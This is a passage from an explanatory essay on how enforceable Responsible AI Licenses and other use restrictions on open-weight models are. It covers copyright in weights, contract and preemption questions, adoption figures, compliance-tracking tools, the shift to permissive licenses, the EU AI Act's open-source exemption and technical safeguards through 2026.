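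Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though nobody writes it by hand, so a developer could argue that they should protect model weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while weights are not a translation of any such text. The developer might also claim copyright in the selection of training data, but an automated scrape of the web involves little creativity, and a trained model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as an adaptation of it. The software that runs a model is probably copyrightable, but users can easily replace it.

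Their reasoning is strong, but they present it as a prediction, and no court has tested it yet. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had raised the same problem on the 2022 panel, warning that a license for something without copyright could be "toothless."

Even if BigScience owned a copyright in the weights, it might not be able to enforce it against someone who used the model to harass people. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. The appeals court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. StarCoder's license makes its copyright grant conditional on obeying the use restrictions, in an attempt to create that connection. But a ban on harassment has little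 to do with copying, and a court might treat it as an ordinary contractual promise despite that wording.

### Is there a contract, and with whom?

OtherCorp probably has a contract with BigScience if it had to click to accept the license before downloading the model. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but many refuse to enforce terms merely posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley report that the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require such a click. Other people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the license changed or missing.

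The pass-on requirement exists for situations like this, where the harasser got the model from OtherCorp rather than BigScience. If OtherCorp puts the prohibitions into its own terms and the harasser accepts them, their contract forbids harassment. If OtherCorp leaves the prohibitions out, the harasser hasn't agreed to them. BigScience could then sue OtherCorp for breaking its promise to pass them on, but it would have no contract claim against the harasser.

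Even if OtherCorp does everything right, Mitchell finds another gap. The license requires OtherCorp to include the prohibitions as an "enforceable provision" but does not make clear who may enforce them. Normally the parties to the agreement could, and here those are OtherCorp and the harasser, not BigScience. OtherCorp has little reason to pay for a lawsuit on behalf of a stranger, and Mitchell cannot tell whether its duty to "require" users to comply obliges it to sue. To enforce the prohibitions himself, the victim would have to persuade a court that the agreement was intended to benefit people like him. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy has made a similar argument against the television maker Vizio, claiming that people who buy a television can enforce the GPL's requirement to share source code.

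A clearer license could solve much of this. Mitchell suggests giving victims and the original developers an explicit right to enforce the prohibitions, and requiring companies like OtherCorp to act against violators and report suspected abuse. He thinks these terms would deter more people. They would probably also put off more companies, because they would have to police their customers.

### Could copyright law defeat the contract?

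A valid contract might still be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can do so even for material that copyright does not protect, because otherwise companies could use contracts to restrict material that Congress left free to use.

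Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that barred commercial use of a database. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its content. In 2024, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system."

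A ban on harassment should be more likely to hold up in court than the terms in the Genius and X cases, because it concerns how someone treats another person and not who may copy what. Henderson and Lemley consider specific restrictions that have least to do with copying the most likely to hold up, and clauses that stop customers from training competing models the least likely. But the less a restriction has to do with copying, the harder it is to enforce through copyright. The harassment clause is therefore most likely to survive as a contractual promise, which does not bind a user who never agreed to it.

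Vagueness is a lesser problem. Kate Downing, another licensing lawyer, wrote in July 2023 that vague wording would probably make some RAIL restrictions unenforceable. Mitchell (2023) replied in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* that she was applying a standard from the wrong area of law. Courts strike down vague criminal statutes to protect people from the government. When a contract is unclear, they interpret it using dictionaries and context and, as a last resort, read it against whoever drafted it. They rarely declare a contract void for being hopelessly indefinite, and doing so would leave the user with no license. Mitchell seems right about contracts, but losing the license would matter much less if nobody owns the weights and users need no permission.

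### Finding the harasser and winning something

BigScience or OtherCorp would also have to show that the harasser used the model. The victim has the messages, but it usually isn't possible to tell from text which model wrote it. If OtherCorp hosts the model, it can check its records and close the harasser's account. OpenAI similarly banned a developer in January 2024 for using its technology to build a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But if the harasser downloaded the weights, OtherCorp has no records to check and no account to close.

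A successful lawsuit would also be worth little. Damages for breach of contract compensate the claimant for a loss, and BigScience gave the model away. A court could order the harasser to stop, but Mitchell points out that such an order would bring in no money to pay the lawyers. The victim might do better to sue under harassment or defamation law instead.

Henderson and Lemley find that other laws offer little help. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the main federal hacking statute has not covered people who merely misuse access they lawfully have, and someone who removes the safety training from downloaded weights already has access to the whole model. The Copyright Office also does not consider bypassing a model's safeguards to be breaking a digital lock under copyright law.

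### Recorded enforcement and the case for deterrence

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. They thought perfect test cases existed, because people had used image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. They suggested that AI companies were reluctant to sue partly because they train their models on material scraped from websites, often against the sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them.

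Two episodes came close to enforcement without testing a use restriction. In March 2023 Meta sent takedown requests alleging that unofficial copies of Llama infringed its copyright, not that anyone had put the model to a prohibited use. It gave up as the model spread and people contested the requests. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that had adapted open-weight models to produce nonconsensual sexual images. That case relied on California's unfair-competition law and did not depend on a model license.

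Mitchell argues that a license can be effective without reaching court, because companies worth suing either follow such terms or avoid the software. He cites IBM's repeated requests for waivers from Crockford's "Good, not Evil" license. IBM's lawyers would not have needed to ask if they had been sure that the clause meant nothing. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit that it would probably win. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

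It is plausible that use restrictions deter misuse, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, partly because a company that quietly decides against using a model leaves no public record. Deterrence also works best on organizations that have lawyers review their licenses, so it would do little to stop an individual harasser. It could make the clauses on discrimination and automated decisions useful, since employers and insurers are among the organizations that might breach them.

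It could also discourage people who mean well. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Llama 3.2's license, which forbids users to bypass safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university might stop testing the model for weaknesses while criminals continue. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Carlo Piana, a board member of the Open Source Initiative, took a similar view when someone submitted an unrelated "Restricted Artificial Intelligence License" for the organization's approval. Writing in a personal capacity in *Approval* (2023), he urged the applicant to reconsider because legislation, unlike licensing, had some chance of making a difference.

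McDuff and colleagues doubt that legislation can cover each model's flaws, such as those of a translation system that is good enough for casual use but dangerous for medical or legal documents.

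## Falling share, rival licenses and regulation, 2025 to 2026

The number of models under RAILs kept growing after January 2024, but the rest of Hugging Face grew much faster. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analyzed 1.7 million models and found licenses on almost 650,000. RAILs covered 12.1 percent of the licensed models, down from an earlier 24 percent, while open-source licenses covered 61.5 percent. In June 2025, *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (Critical Science Reading Group, 2025) listed 77,022 repositories with OpenRAIL labels, up from 41,700 RAIL repositories in January 2024. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number of models.

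Developers' choice of base model may explain both the rise and the fall in RAIL's share. Stable Diffusion's many derivatives had to keep its prohibitions, which produced tens of thousands of RAIL repositories. Developers later built on other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which had permissive licenses. By August 2026 they had made more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report summarized in Sina Finance's *全球开源AI大洗牌 中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

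The 12.1 percent figure probably understates how many models had use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues treat the licenses for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as RAILs. But 12.1 percent of 650,000 is about 79,000, barely more than the 77,022 repositories with OpenRAIL labels, so the count can hardly include the many Llama and Gemma derivatives. The labels are also imprecise. Almost half of those repositories had only the general label for the OpenRAIL family, so a user can't tell from it which list of prohibitions applies.

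The closest figures for 2026 cover only popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. They found permissive licenses on 61.4 percent and acceptable-use policies on 21.2 percent, counting RAILs, Llama's license and Gemma's separate policy. The policy count excludes Qwen, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, because Alibaba had published a usage policy but didn't mention it in the models' documentation or licenses.

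### What people choose when they write their own RAIL

The RAIL Initiative put its license generator online on March 13, 2024. McDuff told VentureBeat at the launch that developers who wrote their own terms were often unsure whether a court would enforce them. Users first choose an open, research-only or proprietary license, then select whether it covers a model, source code, an application or a combination. The generator inserts 10 mandatory clauses and offers 15 optional ones.

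By May 2025 people had created 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. The licensed projects include computer vision for salmon monitoring, AMD's Instella language models, and Roblox's 3D model Cube. More than half of the licenses covered a model, and nearly half covered source code. Research-only licenses were the most common type, so many users wanted more control than they would get from an OpenRAIL, which must allow commercial use.

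McDuff and colleagues report that the most popular clauses dealt with deception, unlawful use and malware. But all 308 licenses contain the ten mandatory clauses, so only the optional ones show what users preferred. Users seldom chose the optional clauses on warfare and on injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing bodily harm. Some users may also have accepted the default list without considering the options, since only about half customized it.

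### Tools for checking compliance

McDuff and colleagues argue that developers now need tools to check whether people obey the licenses. Software companies already scan code for components whose licenses they must follow. A scanner can detect that a program uses StarCoder, but not whether someone is using the program to write malware.

The team suggests a public forum for reporting violations and two ways of tracing models. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern of responses that lets a developer recognize its model inside someone else's product. A watermark is a signal in the output that shows which model produced it. Either could help a victim of AI-generated harassment prove that the messages came from a particular model. Neither would identify the harasser, and a watermark helps only if the harasser has not removed it.

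The IEEE working group on responsible AI licensing worked on standard 2840, which McDuff and colleagues described in 2025 as recently published. They thought it could make the licenses more consistent. More uniform wording would make the licenses easier to find and compare, but it would not help a developer see what users do with a model.

Other researchers have built tools to detect conflicts between licenses. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LiAgent, which uses language models to extract what each license permits, requires and forbids. It flags a conflict when a product's license allows something that a component's license does not. The team reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the 11 involved AI licenses such as Llama 2's and OpenRAIL++. Such a tool can detect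 when a company omits the prohibitions in passing a model on, but not when a user ignores them.

Developers often leave a model's use restrictions out of their application's license. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced models from Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. Of 321 licensed applications that used StarCoder, 314 had no AI-specific license. Across all models with such licenses, the license category carried over to the application only 4.2 percent of the time. Many of these developers may have broken no rule, since a license on their own code does not relicense the model. But anyone who checks only the licenses of those 314 applications won't see StarCoder's prohibitions.

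### Llama, Gemma and ImpACT

Meta's Llama licenses include an acceptable-use policy that resembles Attachment A. BigScience's license forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others," and Meta's policy forbids them to engage in or facilitate harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. Google's policy for Gemma has a similar rule. It also banned sexually explicit content intended as pornography, which BLOOM's license mentions only when it involves minors. Like a RAIL, Gemma's license required anyone who shared the model to give recipients a copy of the terms. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that when developers of Gemma derivatives changed the license label, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

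Llama's license is not an OpenRAIL, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, whatever they use the model for. A social network with 800 million users would need permission even to filter spam with Llama. The requirement gives Meta some control over its largest competitors, but it does nothing to prevent harassment or discrimination.

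The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, based the terms of its ImpACT licenses on how risky it considered each dataset or model. In principle, this avoids imposing the same prohibitions on a spelling corrector and a system that imitates voices. However, the institute must assess the risk in advance, and nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model or dataset.

### Moves toward permissive licenses

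The institute later dropped these restrictions for Dolma, its collection of text for training language models, by moving it from an ImpACT license to ODC-By, which mainly requires attribution. According to McDuff and colleagues, this allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Use restrictions on a dataset can therefore limit a developer's choice of license for models trained on it.

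The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but put its next prominent model, R1, under the MIT license. Tencent made a similar change. McDuff and colleagues list Tencent's earlier Hunyuan-Large among models with use restrictions, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists the preview of Hy4, released in August 2026, under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about nonstandard clauses that no court has tested. Competition for developers is another plausible reason, because a company's lawyers can approve a familiar MIT license faster than a custom list of prohibitions.

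Stability AI is a less clear case. McDuff and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion moved from use restrictions to an open-source license and back. They do not identify the open-source release, and versions 1, 2 and XL all had use restrictions.

In May 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation had introduced this permissive license in 2025. It covers everything a developer chooses to release with a model, such as weights, code, data and documentation, so developers don't have to adapt a software license to cover these materials. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the license's own website, counted 48 releases or groups of releases under OpenMDW by the end of August, 30 of them from Nvidia.

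One argument for RAILs is that open-source licenses do not suit model weights. OpenMDW weakens this argument because it is designed for models and has no use restrictions. Nvidia's decision is weaker evidence that companies are abandoning such restrictions, since Chae and colleagues had already classed its previous open license as permissive.

### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

Some Chinese companies added new conditions in 2026, but these mainly protected their income. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the license for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anyone may download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have total revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. A large cloud provider would therefore need an agreement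 as soon as it offered K3 to customers.

The table combines Huxiu's account with the license labels that Interconnects lists.

| Model | Developer | Main license terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Separate agreement for large companies that sell access to models |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Revenue threshold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Revenue threshold of $20 million |
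| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Its own license |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | MIT |
| Hy4 preview | Tencent | Apache 2.0 |

None of these models uses a standard RAIL. Their custom licenses may also contain rules about conduct, but the changes Huxiu reports concern money. MiniMax had banned all commercial use of its earlier M2.7, so its new terms are looser. Alibaba restricted its largest model and kept a smaller one under Apache 2.0, which attracts developers without giving rival cloud companies its best product for free.

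### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to avoid unusual license terms. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. Article 53(2) exempts providers from both duties if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for the exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

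It is doubtful whether a RAIL qualifies. The article does not specify which restrictions a license may contain, so the answer depends on how the European Commission interprets the term. BLOOM's license grants all four freedoms except for 13 prohibited uses, any one of which would disqualify it under the Open Source Initiative's criteria. Llama's license seems less likely to qualify than BLOOM's because it also denies free use to some companies based on their size.

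A provider that lost the exemption could still lawfully use a RAIL but would have to prepare the documentation. BigCode's license already requires much of this work from anyone who distributes StarCoder. Even with the exemption, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus, for example, released version 1.5 under Apache 2.0 and still published such a summary and a document on their copyright policy (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

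Apertus also shows how developers try to combine a permissive license with rules on use. Before downloading the weights from Hugging Face, people must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the site records their agreement, so they cannot easily claim later that they never saw the rules. But Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for use restrictions and may override a separate policy. A person who gets the weights from someone else under Apache 2.0 has not agreed to the policy.

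### Usage policies for hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its rules much more easily than one that releases the weights under a license. If a customer uses the model to write phishing emails, the company can check the requests against its usage policy and close the account the same day, without going to court or proving that it owns the weights.

This control has drawbacks for users. They have to send their data to the provider, which can change its policy or suspend them by mistake. Chae and colleagues also cite concerns that companies write these rules alone and reveal little about how they enforce them. Someone who has downloaded a model under a RAIL can keep using it while disputing what a clause means.

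Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to many AI models. A RAIL is more useful when a company hosts the model than when someone runs it on a private computer, because the host has to pass on the prohibitions and can see how customers use the model. A developer would also find it easier to pursue one well-known host than thousands of anonymous users.

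Licenses with revenue thresholds could give developers a similar opportunity. Moonshot has to negotiate with large hosts anyway and could ask them to monitor for misuse in return for permission. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has held talks with Microsoft and DigitalOcean, but the talks were about a share of revenue.

### Licenses and technical safeguards

According to Mozilla, U.S. policymakers had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it by September 2026. If powerful models remain available for download, developers need ways to reduce misuse that do not depend on controlling access. McDuff and colleagues had predicted that developers who could not trace violations might deliberately weaken their models in certain fields.

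Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the strongest open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from two later stages of training. The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 percent before the removal to 81 percent afterward. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot then released the weights in early November.

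The removal affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who never read its license. But the effect was modest, because a model that scores 81 percent can still exploit many software flaws. Someone with suitable data might also be able to train the missing skills back in.

Removing knowledge from a model also affects all users alike. If a model can't find a way into a hospital's network, it can't help the hospital's security team or a criminal do so. A license can allow the hospital to test its own network and forbid the criminal to attack it, but the criminal is much less likely to obey.

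Some people who want to restrict harmful uses no longer rely on the license. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of which AI systems should count as public goods, identifies weak enforcement against later users as the main limitation of RAILs. It says this is partly why the experts involved put the duty to do no harm into separate criteria.

Chae and colleagues would keep use restrictions in the license but add other safeguards. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 with an acceptable-use policy. Users would acknowledge safety information before downloading a model and would have a way to report misuse. Platforms such as Hugging Face could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A clear prohibition in the license would give a platform grounds to act without waiting for a court, though removing a model would not recall copies already downloaded.
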